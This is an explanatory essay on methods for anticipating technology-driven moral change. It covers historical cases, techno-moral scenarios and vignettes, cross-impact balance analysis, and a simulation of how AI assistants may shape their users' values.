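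*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024) explains a common weakness in studies that link the distant past to the present. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so two unrelated things that both vary smoothly across a map can look strongly connected. One of the paper's checks replaces the supposed historical cause with random noise that varies just as smoothly, and tests whether the noise also appears to explain the present. The plough result has held up fairly well against such concerns. *Revisiting the ancient origins of gender inequality* (Vu, 2025) found that it held after accounting for spatial dependence, and FORRT's replication record, *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, lists a 2024 reanalysis by Baiardi and Naghi that found an even larger effect on women's employment.

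Cable television seems to have changed values within months, while the plough's influence on values has outlasted the farming that produced it. Withdrawing a technology may therefore not reverse its moral effects, and these cases do not establish a standard speed at which values shift.

### Which possibilities deserve attention?

Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, published two years before the list of six mechanisms, proposed a systematic way to study the future of values. An axiology is a view of what is good or bad, whose interests count, how these goods and beings rank, and whether people should maximise, protect or otherwise respond to what they value. Researchers would map the possible axiologies and study how a civilisation might move between them. It might gain, lose or rerank values, or count the interests of more or fewer beings. New ideas can cause these shifts, as can material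 changes such as new technologies. Researchers would look for the causes in history, comparisons between cultures and small experiments.

The number of possible value systems is enormous. Three values can be ranked by importance in 6 ways, but ten can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways, and each value can also be reinterpreted. Danaher suggests keeping to plausible axiologies (systems of values), partly by using goods that philosophers already recognise, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship. Hopster replies that such a list is too narrow, because it would have left out values that emerged over the course of history, such as sustainability. Hopster would start from the current state of the world and consider only realistic possibilities, those that a known mechanism or a precedent supports.

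This rule is sensible, but a precedent is weak support. A forecaster can cite the pill as a precedent for moral change under technological pressure, or the Dutch debate as one for moral stability. Precedents are also unavailable when something is new. In 1950 nobody could have pointed to an earlier case of brain death, but people could have reasoned that a machine able to keep a heart beating without a working brain would make it hard to say who was dead. For a new technology, a well-understood mechanism is therefore better support than a precedent.

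Even so, there may be too many realistic possibilities to examine. Hopster recommends starting with the changes that would do the most harm, then checking whether they are realistic. Similarly, the UN's climate panel judged a collapse of the Gulf Stream this century highly unlikely, but Hopster would probably still count it as a realistic possibility, and it would do so much damage that planners should consider it. Danaher also describes the aim as scenario planning rather than exact prediction. Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, adds that the field should study disagreements and compare different axiologies. That fits the history of the pill, which didn't change the values of a whole society at once.

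### From past cases to AI

The best-known cases are a biased sample, because people write about technologies that changed morals, such as the contraceptive pill, and rarely about those that didn't. Nickel and colleagues chose their cases partly because earlier authors had discussed them, and they acknowledge that the cases cover a narrow range of history and subject matter.

Studying only the technologies that changed morals can distort a forecast. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 technologies appeared over a century and 20 of them changed a moral norm. All 20 had a plausible mechanism for doing so, but so did 120 of the 180 that changed nothing. A historian who studies only those 20 will find a mechanism every time. Yet for a new technology with a plausible mechanism, the chance of a change is 20 / (20 + 120), or about 14%. To estimate the real figure, researchers would have to select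 technologies without regard to whether they changed norms, such as every medical device that a regulator approved in a given year, and then look for changes. The Dutch debate helps a little because its central principles held, but it too attracted attention because people argued about it.

Separating AI's effect on morals from other causes will be at least as hard as it was for the pill. AI companions arrived when smartphones and social media were already changing how friends keep in touch. If people are less patient with slow replies in 2030, several technologies will be plausible causes.

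The forecast also depends heavily on which past technology one compares AI with. For example, each comparison would imply something different for AI companions and friendship.

| Comparison | Reason to choose it | Implied forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cable television | Companions bring unfamiliar expectations into the home | Some people's stated attitudes shift within a year |
| The pill | Companions offer a private choice that others may condemn | Norms shift over ten to fifteen years, amid open argument |
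| The ventilator | Companions create cases that existing words don't fit | The norms stay, but "friend" changes its meaning |
| Organ transplantation | Companions press on principles that people hold firmly | The principles hold and practices adapt around them |
| The plough | Companions change who does the work of listening and comforting | Norms shift slowly and outlast the product |

Each reason has some merit, so a forecaster's choice of row largely determines the prediction. It would be more honest to state the range that all five rows imply, or to commit in advance to one comparison and name an early sign that would show the comparison is wrong.

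### What is different about AI

The *speed* of AI development weakens inferences about how long moral change takes more than inferences about how it happens. The cable television case already showed that stated attitudes can change in months. Institutions were much slower, and the Harvard committee reported more than a decade after doctors first faced the problem. An AI company could replace its model many times in that period, so the system that first made people uncertain might be gone before anyone agreed on a rule for it.

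Personalisation makes a bigger difference. Viewers across India watched the same soap operas, which pushed most of them towards urban attitudes. A chatbot that adapts to each user could push one person towards stricter views of friendship and another towards looser ones. The average view might then stay the same while individual views diverged, and a study designed like the one in India would show no effect. Nickel and colleagues suspect that social media already has a somewhat similar effect, dividing people into groups that no longer take part in a shared inquiry.

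The analogy between AI and earlier technologies is weakest where people can discuss moral questions with the technology itself. In 1957, anaesthesiologists took their uncertainty about ventilators to the Pope, and newspapers, surgeons and philosophers joined the discussion over the next decade. Someone who now wonders whether it is wrong to prefer a chatbot to a friend can ask the chatbot, and people already ask chatbots other moral questions. The chatbot can therefore help settle the question in private, possibly before the person has discussed it with anyone else. If many people do this, there may be less of the public argument that historians used to reconstruct the earlier cases, and forecasters who wait for a controversy could miss the change.

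Earlier technologies also reached many people. By 2006, nearly 70 million Indian households had cable or satellite television. But cable spread village by village, as local entrepreneurs bought dishes and signed up their neighbours, so researchers could compare villages that had it with villages that didn't yet. An AI company can release a model in most of the world on the same day. It could also release an AI companion in some regions a year before others, which would give researchers the same kind of comparison.

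## How are techno-moral scenarios and vignettes made, and what do they deliver?

Forecasters can find several historical precedents but have no rule for choosing among them. Some philosophers of technology have therefore tried writing out possible futures, including the moral disagreements people would have in them. These accounts, called techno-moral scenarios, describe how a technology and a society's morality might change each other. In *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding explain how to write one and illustrate the procedure with a scenario about medical nanotechnology and experiments on human beings.

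The method belongs to technology assessment, but it grew out of dissatisfaction with the field's existing tools. Most of them focus on hard impacts, and those that deal with ethics often rely on a checklist. Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, describe a checklist by Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson, with nine items that developers are meant to discuss repeatedly while they build a product. A team making an AI companion would reach "privacy" and ask whether the app could leak what users confide in it. That question is useful, but it takes today's idea of privacy for granted, so it wouldn't lead the team to ask whether people who confide in software every night will still care who reads what they share.

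The ninth item on Palm and Hansson's list is "impact on human values", but Arnaldi points out in *Retooling Techno-Moral Scenarios* (2018) that it is only one item among many. Ordinary scenario studies have a similar fault. According to 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, they tend to show societies without disputes and to treat moral beliefs as if technology could not affect them.

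In their chapter of *Evaluating New Technologies* (Sollie and Düwell, 2009), Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink distinguish a technology's *morally relevant* consequences from its *moral* ones. A leak of private confessions from the app is morally relevant, because we can judge it by standards we already have. A moral consequence is a change in the standards themselves, such as in what people regard as a leak. Checklists mostly identify the first kind. Techno-moral scenarios are for the second, and they describe a change without approving or condemning it.

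### The three steps

The procedure relies on a view of morality that its inventors took from Dewey. People follow most of their moral routines, such as not killing others, without noticing them. When a new technology disrupts a routine, people argue about it until they change the technology, their morals or both.

A scenario writer begins by sketching the moral landscape. The writer chooses a technology and decides what it could feasibly do, then describes the norms it would encounter and how people settled earlier disputes about similar things. For instance, someone studying drugs that help employees concentrate might look at doping in sport.

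The next step is to generate controversies. The writer can draw on existing arguments, because people argue about new technologies in much the same way each time. Swierstra and the Dutch technology researcher Arie Rip compiled these recurring arguments under the name NEST-ethics, where NEST stands for "new and emerging science and technology".

| The argument appeals to | What promoters tend to argue | What critics tend to reply |
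|---|---|---|
| Consequences | It will make people healthier, safer or richer | The promise is hype, the side effects are worse, there is a better way, or the goal isn't worth having |
| Rights and duties | People have a right to it, or at least a right to buy it if it harms nobody else | That right doesn't apply here, supports the opposite conclusion, or matters less than another one |
| Justice | Prices will fall and everyone will benefit in the end | The benefits won't reach the poor without political help |
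| The good life | Humanity has always pushed back its limits | Some limits give life its meaning, and a social problem needs a social solution |
| Moral change itself | We accepted something similar before and will get used to this too | It is the first step on a slippery slope |

Each argument tends to provoke a particular reply, so the writer can build long chains of argument and reply. For example, when critics warn of unforeseen side effects, promoters typically answer that engineers will find unforeseen solutions.

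This step can only produce shifts that people argue about. That matters a good deal for AI, because the step will miss value drift that nobody disputes and moral doubts that people settle in private with a chatbot.

Finally, the writer judges which resolutions of the controversy are plausible. The chapter in Sollie and Düwell's volume offers the rule of thumb that a moral principle changes more slowly the more abstract it is and the more settings it has survived. Autonomy began as an idea about the political status of Italian city-states and later appeared in religious disputes, Kant's philosophy and medical ethics, so it will probably last. The rule that patients must give informed consent is a more specific version of autonomy and changes faster. The question of whether doctors should ask a ten-year-old for consent is more specific still, and the answer may change from one decade to the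 next.

The rule of thumb is sensible, but it has failed badly at least once. The chapter acknowledges that belief in a "natural" hierarchy between men and women was about as old and widespread as any principle, yet it lost much of its force within a few decades, partly because of the contraceptive pill. A forecaster who trusted the rule in 1960 would have been wrong about the best-known case of techno-moral change.

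After settling one controversy, the writer repeats the second and third steps, using the resolution as the starting point for the next controversy. The story can also branch. The method's inventors recommend writing several scenarios, such as one in which the technology adapts to morality and one in which morality adapts to the technology, although Floridi and Strait describe the method as a search for the single most likely scenario.

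### The obesity pill

The chapter's example is a drug that would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. The chapter identifies two rival ways of talking about obesity in the Netherlands at the time. In one, body weight was a matter of willpower and personal duty, while in the other, popular among scientists and policymakers, the environment was to blame and the state should make healthy living easier.

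Promoters of the pill would promise an end to obesity and its costs. They would add that nobody has grounds to deny others the pill, and that it will become cheap enough for nearly everyone. The believers in willpower would be outraged that people could buy a healthy body when they ought to earn it. Since they value autonomy themselves, they would have trouble opposing free choice, so they might argue instead that the pill replaces dependence on the body with dependence on medicine. The policymakers would object that the poor might not be able to afford the pill, that the rich would lose interest in healthier surroundings for everyone, and that a person who needs medication for life isn't really healthy.

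Promoters might tell the first camp that self-control was only ever a substitute for better technology, and suggest to the second that rich customers could serve as voluntary test subjects.

Both camps wanted people to be a healthy weight, but one wanted them to get there through a strong will and the other through a healthy environment. The pill would threaten both camps by letting people reach a healthy weight without either. Checking only whether the pill makes people healthier would have missed this.

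*Obesity in 2020* (Swierstra and Keulartz, 2011) presents three scenarios, each told by a narrator living in 2020 who shares the dominant view of that world and is rather smug about it. In the first two, genetic research has produced no cure. In one, it has shown people their individual risks, so society holds them responsible for their own weight and won't pay for those who ignore the advice. In the other, similar knowledge has led society to blame food companies, advertisers and employers, and the state screens everyone from childhood.

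The third imagined world has the pill. The government first subsidises it for a small group of patients whom diets can't help, and the pill then spreads over the internet as a lifestyle drug. People begin to see obesity as a disease rather than a sin, and exercise as a waste of time. A few conservatives start to praise "natural" weight control as more authentic, a value that hardly anyone had needed before there was an artificial alternative.

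The first two worlds show how little the technology determines by itself. Their science is much the same, but people in them reach opposite conclusions about who is to blame, because Swierstra and Keulartz assumed a political mood favouring privatisation in one and a reaction against it in the other.

### Vignettes and workshops

A full scenario can run to many pages, so researchers who want people's reactions often use vignettes, which are short stories about invented people in a specified situation. Survey respondents usually choose from a list of fixed answers after the story, while people in interviews or discussion groups get more open questions and can explain what the situation means to them. Researchers have presented vignettes as text, audio and video.

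A vignette gives people a concrete case to judge. Most people can offer only a general opinion on whether AI companions will damage friendship, but they can say more about a specific situation. In one invented example, Mira's father dies on a Monday, and that evening she tells both her friend Tom and her AI companion. The companion answers in four seconds, and Tom answers on Wednesday. On Thursday, Mira tells Tom that he has let her down. A researcher could ask respondents whether she is being fair, and give half of them a version in which she has no companion. If fewer people in that half sided with Mira, it would suggest that the companion changes how people judge the friend.

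Even then, a vignette about 2035 would measure only how people today react to it. People living in 2035 may react differently because their values have shifted. Vignettes are better evidence about which features of a case people find troubling than about what they will eventually accept.

In the original method, researchers write the scenarios and the public only responds to them. Arnaldi adapted the method so that ordinary people could build the scenarios in a workshop, and tried it with students in Padua in 2017. Participants first invent a main character. They then go through the usual steps, helped by extra questions such as whether people in this world mostly compete or cooperate, and whether the technology promises to protect them from something or give them something new.

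Arnaldi's larger addition concerns responsibility. Participants write four endings, each of which handles responsibility in a different way: punishing whoever is at fault, compensating victims through insurance, holding back when the dangers are uncertain, or having developers and the public steer the technology together. They then discuss which elements could coexist and combine them into a more realistic ending. (Formal models can check this kind of consistency by calculation.)

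The sample story is about Frans, a 45-year-old financial analyst whose boss wants him to get a brain implant to work faster. Frans worries that the implant might overheat, that he can afford only a cheap one, and that work would be less satisfying if it took no effort. In the version where responsibility is based on fault, people sue the manufacturers and employers. In the insurance version, manufacturers are insured against malfunctions, and Frans wants his employer to pay for regular neurological exams. In both versions, and in a third that combines them, Frans has a mortgage and takes the implant anyway. The rules about responsibility change who pays if something goes wrong, but whether Frans can realistically refuse depends on the fierce competition that the story assumes from the start. That assumption affects the moral outcome more than any of the later steps.

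### An AI case: consent to a network of agents

Ranisch and Salloch organised their study of agentic AI in medicine by mechanism rather than by the three steps, but it contains most of the material needed for them. In one example, taken from other researchers, a network of AI agents looks after an imagined patient with pelvic pain. One agent acts as her general practitioner, others deal with radiology, pathology and surgery, and another gives advice from her insurer. Such systems might one day order tests and adjust drug doses themselves. What would happen to informed consent, the norm that someone explains a treatment to the patient and she agrees before it begins?

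*Sketching the landscape.* During the second half of the twentieth century, respect for the patient's own choice displaced the older view that the doctor knows best. Patients now expect an explanation, a chance to refuse and an identifiable person who answers for the result. This much is uncontroversial, but the writer also has to choose a precedent. If it is the struggle against medical paternalism, the network looks like a threat to a hard-won right because it brings back the old attitude as what some ethicists call "computer paternalism". If it is the hospital laboratory, the network looks harmless, because patients agree to a blood test without being asked to approve each machine used to analyse it. Both comparisons are fair, but choosing one begins to tilt the scenario for or against the network.

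*Generating the controversy.* Promoters would claim that the network catches what a tired doctor misses, and that patients have a right to the best care available. Critics would reply that each agent works from the previous one's output, so a small early mistake can grow, and that a patient can't meaningfully agree to a process her own doctor can't explain. Promoters could then appeal to autonomy themselves, arguing that a competent adult may hand a decision to whomever she trusts. Critics would answer that she should hand it to someone who can be held to account, and that in a network there may be no such person. Promoters would then probably cite a precedent, such as the millions of people who have accepted a general anaesthetic without understanding how it works.

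All of this follows the table above fairly closely, and it could go on for pages. The writer decides when to stop and whose objections to include. A scenario about one articulate adult leaves out children, patients who can't decide for themselves and people who find medical information hard to follow, and each of these groups would raise different problems about consent.

*Judging the resolutions.* At least three endings seem plausible:

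- Hospitals keep the present norm and make developers change the network so that it stops at important points and asks the patient. Ranisch and Salloch recommend looking for such points.
- Patients sign a general permission at the start, and "consent" gradually comes to mean agreeing to let the system take care of things.
- Patients give general permission for routine steps and separate permission for anything irreversible, and a named doctor answers for the whole.

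The rule of thumb about abstract principles doesn't help much here, because all three endings preserve autonomy. It only counts against an ending in which patients lose their say altogether. To choose among the three, the writer has to guess which pressures will be strongest, and the method provides no basis for that guess. Short-staffed hospitals that compete on speed would favour the second ending, while courts that hold hospitals liable would favour the third.

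Ranisch and Salloch separate changes that are inherent in a technology from those that depend on how people use it. Their example of an inherent change is the conflict between opaque systems and meaningful consent. This distinction can help the writer predict where conflict will arise, but not how it will be resolved, because the second ending would resolve it by changing what people regard as meaningful consent.

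For other shifts, even the direction is uncertain. If AI rarely makes mistakes in diagnosis, people may become less forgiving of doctors who do. Or they may see that humans and machines both fail sometimes, and become more forgiving. A competent writer could produce a convincing scenario for either outcome.

The uncertainty grows with each round. Suppose general permission is accepted. Patients with a personal health assistant may then let the assistant give that permission, which starts a new argument about whether this is still the patient's own consent. If every controversy has three plausible endings, three rounds produce 27 possible futures. A writer who picks the right ending 70% of the time, which seems generous, has a 0.7³ chance of getting all three right, or about 34%. The later chapters of a long scenario usually read as smoothly as the first, but they are much less reliable.

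### Speculation and hype

Critics have long accused this kind of work of "speculative ethics", which treats far-fetched possibilities as if they were already real. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann goes further in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, arguing that preparing for the future doesn't require knowledge of it, and that looking too hard for such knowledge can make people worse at noticing what is in front of them.

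In one example, physics students had to run across a basketball court and drop a ball so that it would land on a mark. Many let go directly above the mark, although they knew about inertia and could have predicted that the ball would keep moving forward. Basketball players can do this without relying on physics. Likewise, firefighters train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power station without forecasting that one will. Nordmann thinks fracking surprised policymakers because they were watching for the latest scientific breakthroughs and it was an old idea.

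On this view, a hospital would do better to get good at spotting and correcting problems than to commission scenarios about 2035. That is a strong argument, particularly because AI products change every few months. But to detect a shift in the meaning of consent, the hospital has to know to look for it and has to ask patients about it *before* the system arrives, because it can't collect those answers afterward. A scenario can suggest what to ask even if all of its endings turn out to be wrong.

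Nordmann's other objection is harder to answer. By the time a technology has transformed society, people will have fitted it into their lives and values, so they will judge it differently from us. We can't really imagine having different values, and condemning their technology on their behalf is paternalistic. Nordmann would rather treat scenarios as proposals, like the old utopias, and ask whether such a world would be good for people like us, without pretending that it is coming.

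The scenario writers can reply that they meant to describe changed values and leave the verdict open. The narrators of *Obesity in 2020* are an attempt to do what Nordmann considers impossible, and they are at least recognisably unlike the people who wrote them. The charge of paternalism is also weaker when the shift is close. If AI changes what patients expect within five years, the patients affected will mostly be today's patients, who may reasonably object to how they are about to change. Nordmann's alternative is good for public debate, but it gives up on anticipation, since a proposal doesn't indicate what is likely to happen.

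The objection still holds, but only as a warning about how to use the results. If most people in a workshop today reject the general permission in the second ending, a hospital has reason to be careful now, but their rejection isn't evidence that patients in 2035 will feel wronged.

A different complaint is that imagining the effects of powerful AI serves as advertising for the industry. Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2025), considers this along with the worries that such work distracts from present harms and treats technology as destiny. Lazar responds that ethicists should stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures we can understand fairly well from what we know about today's AI and institutions. They should look for particular features that make good or bad results more likely, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For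 example, AI agents that act for their users will arrive in an economy dominated by a few large platforms, so they will tend to concentrate power further unless someone designs them differently.

Lazar thinks that conditional claims like this one can't plausibly feed hype, and that whether attention to future risks draws attention away from present ones is an empirical question. The second point seems right, but the first may not hold for scenarios, because a vignette works by making readers forget the "if". A reader who remembers Frans and his implant may well come to think that such implants are nearly here.

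The horizon also fits techno-moral scenarios less well than it first appears. Lazar limits uncertainty by keeping the present social environment roughly fixed. That is reasonable for one round of controversy, but by the second round, people's morals and their social environment have both changed. A scenario that stays strictly within the horizon therefore keeps its most defensible part but loses most of what distinguished it from a checklist.

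### What the method reaches, and its missing track record

Scenarios are good at the first of the four levels of foresight. They describe specific shifts, such as "consent" coming to mean a general permission, and explain how each might come about. They can be written before a product exists, when developers can still change it easily, and no other method needs so little data. They can indicate the direction of a shift only conditionally, because a set of scenarios usually contains several directions and no probabilities. They can't show how large a shift will be or reliably date it. The year in *Obesity in 2020* is part of the setting, and Swierstra and Keulartz state that they aren't trying to predict the future. Scenarios also can't show how much of a shift is due to AI.

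Scenarios will miss some concerns even when the aim is only to name them. Floridi and Strait warn that a writer who relies on past debates may overlook a concern that is new, or one that matters to people whom the earlier literature left out. They also note that the method gives little help in deciding which controversy is most pressing.

None of the works discussed here compares a past techno-moral scenario with later events, so they don't show how often the shifts named in scenarios happen. Floridi and Strait say that foresight methods are more reliable for small, local moral changes than for changes in broad principles, but they give no success rates. The method is well over a decade old, and its inventors have also applied it to genetic screening, in *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink), so there are past scenarios to check.

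The obesity scenarios would be a good place to start. In two of the three, the Dutch health council recommends regular genetic tests for everyone in 2012, and anyone could look up whether it did. Drugs such as semaglutide have since come into wide use for weight loss, so a researcher could also compare the imagined arguments about a pill with the real arguments about these drugs. The comparison would need some care, because these drugs work largely by reducing appetite, whereas the imagined pill let people eat whatever they wanted. The cheerful hedonism of the third scenario depended on that freedom.

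A fair score would also have to account for how easy some predictions are. A scenario that predicts complaints about unequal access will nearly always be right, because people make that complaint about almost every expensive new technology. The score should therefore use the list of NEST-ethics arguments, with the product's name filled in, as a baseline and count only what a scenario adds to it, such as the prediction that people would start to praise "natural" weight control.

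But some predictions may fail because people acted on them. Lazar argues that biased algorithms have done less damage than the research literature suggested they might, because researchers warned about them early and developers responded. That may be true, but anyone whose prediction failed could offer the same explanation. To tell a useful warning from a mistaken one, scenario writers would have to record in advance what they expect if nobody acts, and someone would then have to check whether anybody did.

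## What do formal models add to written scenarios?

Scenario writers use judgement to decide which pressures will prevail and whether the parts of an imagined society fit together. This is manageable with three or four factors, but ten factors with two or three states each allow thousands of combinations, and a writer will develop perhaps four of them. Formal models replace some of this judgement with calculation. The modeller specifies which factors influence which others, and how strongly, then calculates the outcome instead of choosing it.

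Researchers have applied two kinds of model to value change. Cross-impact balances identify which possible futures are internally consistent. A newer model from Google DeepMind uses equations to track people whose AI assistants both learn and influence their values.

### Futures that hold together

de Wildt and Schweizer (2022), in *Exploring value change*, used cross-impact balances to study how the importance of values might change. The analyst first chooses factors, such as the enforcement of privacy law, and gives each a few possible states, such as weak, middle and strong. The analyst then takes the factors in pairs and scores how far each state of one promotes or hinders each state of the other, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). Only direct influences get a score, because the calculation would otherwise count indirect ones twice. A scenario consists of one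 state for each factor.

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, gives the exact test. Write C_ij(k, l) for the score that state k of factor i gives to state l of factor j, and z_i for the state of factor i in the scenario. The support for state l of factor j is then

support_j(l) = Σ C_ij(z_i, l), summed over all the other factors i

A scenario is consistent if the influences on each factor support its state in the scenario at least as strongly as any alternative, so they don't push any factor into a different state.

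Suppose, as an invented example, that three factors matter for friendship: whether few or many people use AI companions, whether the norm about reply times is relaxed or strict, and whether people rarely or often let an AI assistant answer friends for them. Each factor has only two states, so one number is enough to describe each influence. A positive number means a push towards "many", "strict" or "often", and a negative number means a push towards the opposite state.

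| If this is the case | Push on companion use | Push on reply norm | Push on automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few use companions | | −2 | 0 |
| Many use companions | | +2 | 0 |
| The norm is relaxed | −1 | | −2 |
| The norm is strict | +1 | | +2 |
| Automatic replies are rare | 0 | 0 | |
| Automatic replies are common | 0 | −1 | |

The scores amount to a small theory in which companions make the norm stricter. A stricter norm makes friendship more tiring, which makes companions more attractive and gives people a reason to automate their replies. Automatic replies then weaken the norm slightly, because a quick answer no longer proves much.

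Now take a future that a companion company might describe, in which many people use companions, the norm stays relaxed and automatic replies are rare. The push on the norm is +2 from companions and 0 from automatic replies. The total is +2, which favours a strict norm, so the scenario fails. The same sum for all eight combinations gives:

| Companions | Norm | Automatic replies | Total pushes (companions, norm, replies) | Result |
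|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Relaxed | Rarely | −1, −2, −2 | Consistent |
| Few | Relaxed | Often | −1, −3, −2 | Replies don't fit |
| Few | Strict | Rarely | +1, −2, +2 | Nothing fits |
| Few | Strict | Often | +1, −3, +2 | Companions and norm don't fit |
| Many | Relaxed | Rarely | −1, +2, −2 | Companions and norm don't fit |
| Many | Relaxed | Often | −1, +1, −2 | Nothing fits |
| Many | Strict | Rarely | +1, +2, +2 | Replies don't fit |
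| Many | Strict | Often | +1, +1, +2 | Consistent |

Only two futures are consistent, one much like the recent past and one in which all three factors have changed. An analyst can also repair an inconsistent scenario by repeatedly correcting the factor that fits worst. In the company's future, that factor is the norm, which becomes strict. The assumed frequency of automatic replies then no longer fits, and changing it to common makes the scenario consistent. It would be a mistake to read these steps as a history, because the result depends on how the analyst makes the corrections. If the analyst corrects all the misfits at once, the same starting point leads to an endless cycle.

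The result also depends heavily on individual scores. If the effect of automatic replies on the norm is scored −3 instead of −1, the total push on the norm in the last row drops from +1 to −1, and only the old world remains consistent. If companions also stay popular whatever happens to friendship, no combination is consistent. Instead, a strict norm leads people to automate their replies, automation relaxes the norm, people go back to answering for themselves, and the norm tightens again. An analyst who looked only for stable futures would miss this cycle, although it may be the most interesting possibility in the example.

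### Voice assistants and mosquitoes

de Wildt and Schweizer's main case was voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which have to listen continually in order to notice a request. They wanted to know whether two values would become more important: privacy, and "sociality", by which they meant how far owners feel responsible for telling guests about the device. They chose ten factors with the help of one expert, an ethicist of technology at Delft. They took the scores from the research literature and discussed the doubtful ones with the same expert.

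Of 5,184 possible combinations, 12 were consistent, and they formed two clusters of six. In one cluster, governments enforce privacy law moderately or strongly, manufacturers improve their privacy controls, visitors come to accept the devices, and both values have low importance. In the other, enforcement is weak, the controls don't improve, visitors object, and both values have high importance.

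The scenarios within a cluster are nearly identical. Those in the first differ only in whether enforcement is middling or strong and in how open people are to diversity. The calculation therefore reduces thousands of combinations to two stories and shows that enforcement decides between them. Designers can then watch enforcement, and if it looks likely to stay weak, it makes sense to build in a way of telling guests about the device.

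But the finding partly follows from de Wildt and Schweizer's definition of an important value as one with many associated problems. Strong enforcement reduces privacy problems, so privacy becomes "unimportant" in the model, even if citizens demanded that enforcement because they cared deeply about privacy and still do. In the model, enforcement also influences other factors, but none of them influence it. If public anger about privacy could push governments to act, the second cluster might be unstable.

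Their other case concerned gene drives, which are engineered genetic changes that spread through a wild population, in this case mosquitoes that carry malaria. The method narrowed the possibilities much less, to 36 consistent scenarios in eight clusters, but public health and ecological stability were never both of low importance in these scenarios. Based on these scores, the dispute over gene drives does not simply go away, which matters to a company deciding whether to invest.

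### Why consistency is not probability

A consistent scenario isn't necessarily a likely one. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues criticise the method from the perspective of people who assess nuclear waste repositories and must not underestimate a danger. They cite a published example in which only 3 of 324 scenarios pass the consistency test, and they construct a set of scores for which none do. If analysts develop only the consistent scenarios, they may overlook risks in the rest.

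This objection is strong for value change, because societies can live for a long time with combinations that don't fit together. For about fifteen years, hospitals had ventilators but no agreed criteria for brain death. That combination would probably have failed the test, yet doctors most needed guidance during those years. Salo and colleagues propose asking experts for probabilities, or ranges of them, and then calculating the highest and lowest overall risk consistent with their answers. This method is more rigorous, but experts may have no basis for assigning probabilities to moral change.

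Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, kept the consistency test but tried to make it less sensitive to individual scores. They applied it to Germany's energy transition, using 15 factors with three possible states each, or more than 14 million combinations. They assigned a confidence level to every score, altered the scores at random many times, and counted how often a scenario still passed. The same procedure would suit value change, since it would show how much the strict-norm future in the friendship example depends on a single number.

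They also replaced the human experts with one language model playing five of them. This is cheap and leaves a full transcript of the reasoning, but the five characters probably share the model's blind spots. The method is also awkward for this subject, because a forecast of how AI will change human values would rest on an AI system's opinion.

Ross and Ross warn that a combination can pass the test without making a coherent story. In the voice-assistant case, for example, the results show people in the weak-enforcement cluster setting new standards of etiquette, but de Wildt and Schweizer's explanation of that cluster has them sticking to old habits. The method also can't produce a value that the analyst left out at the start. And because it describes an average person, it would miss a society split between people who care about privacy and people who don't.

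### People, assistants and a changing world

Simulations represent change over time, which the basic consistency test doesn't, though simulated time may not correspond to real time. In *Modelling Value Change*, de Wildt and van de Poel (2024) simulated societies whose values change when existing ones can't deal with the moral problems that new technologies create. Their simulation reproduced four familiar patterns, including sudden moral revolutions and societies that keep using a technology they find unacceptable. Building it forced them to state their theory precisely, which they consider a main advantage of modelling. But the simulation measures time in "ticks" and doesn't distinguish one specific value from another, and they leave open whether it fits real societies. Reproducing known patterns is also a weak test, since a rival theory might reproduce them too.

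Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, put AI at the centre. In their model, everyone has a personal assistant, and a person's values are a list of numbers, one for each of 60 dimensions in most of the simulations. Three such lists matter for each person:

- V is what the person values now.
- M is the assistant's picture of what the person values.
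- E, the "environment", is the set of values that would serve the person best in present circumstances.

At every step, the assistant updates its picture by mixing in a little of what the person values now:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

The number λ is the assistant's learning rate. When it is 0.1, the new picture is nine parts old picture and one part current values. Meanwhile, the person's values change as well:

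V(t+1) = V(t) + w · [E(t) − V(t)] + α · [M(t) − V(t)] + c · [F(t) − V(t)] + noise

The term with w represents learning from experience, which moves people towards values that suit their circumstances. The term with α represents the assistant's influence, which moves people towards its estimate of their values. F is the average of the values held by a person's social contacts, and c is the strength of those contacts' influence. The noise represents people trying things out.

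α measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. Tomašev and colleagues call it "alignment strength" but concede that the term is unusual. The influence pulls the user back toward what they used to want, because the assistant's picture of them is always slightly out of date. For example, an assistant that learned last year that its user wanted to be left alone might still draft polite refusals to invitations the user has begun to want.

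A single step shows the two main forces. Suppose, ignoring friends and noise, that on one dimension E is 10, V is 6 and M is 4, with w = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Experience moves the person up by 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the assistant moves them down by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. The person stays at 6, although their circumstances favour 10. The assistant's picture of the person moves up to 4.2, so its pull is slightly weaker at the next step and the person begins to move up.

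### The lag that user feedback would miss

Suppose now that the environment drifts steadily at speed v. After a while the person and the assistant drift at the same speed, each some distance behind. For the assistant to keep moving at speed v, its correction λ · (V − M) must equal v, so the gap between person and assistant is

V − M = v / λ

For the person to keep moving at speed v, the pull of experience minus the pull of the assistant must also equal v:

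w · (E − V) − α · (v / λ) = v

Solving for the person's distance from the environment gives

E − V = v · (α + λ) / (λ · w)

The following results use the simulations' default settings, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. The unit is the distance the environment drifts in one step.

| Assistant's influence (α) | Person's lag behind the environment | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
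| 0.1 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 10 |

People lag by 20 steps even when the assistant has no influence, because learning takes time. An influence of 0.1 doubles the lag. But the last column, which a developer would naturally check, is the same in every row, so a company that asked its users whether the assistant understood them would not detect the larger lag. It would have to compare them with something outside the relationship, such as people who don't have an assistant.

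Use of the assistant wouldn't fall either. In the model, the chance that someone uses it depends only on the gap between the two:

P(use) = exp(−γ · |V − M|²)

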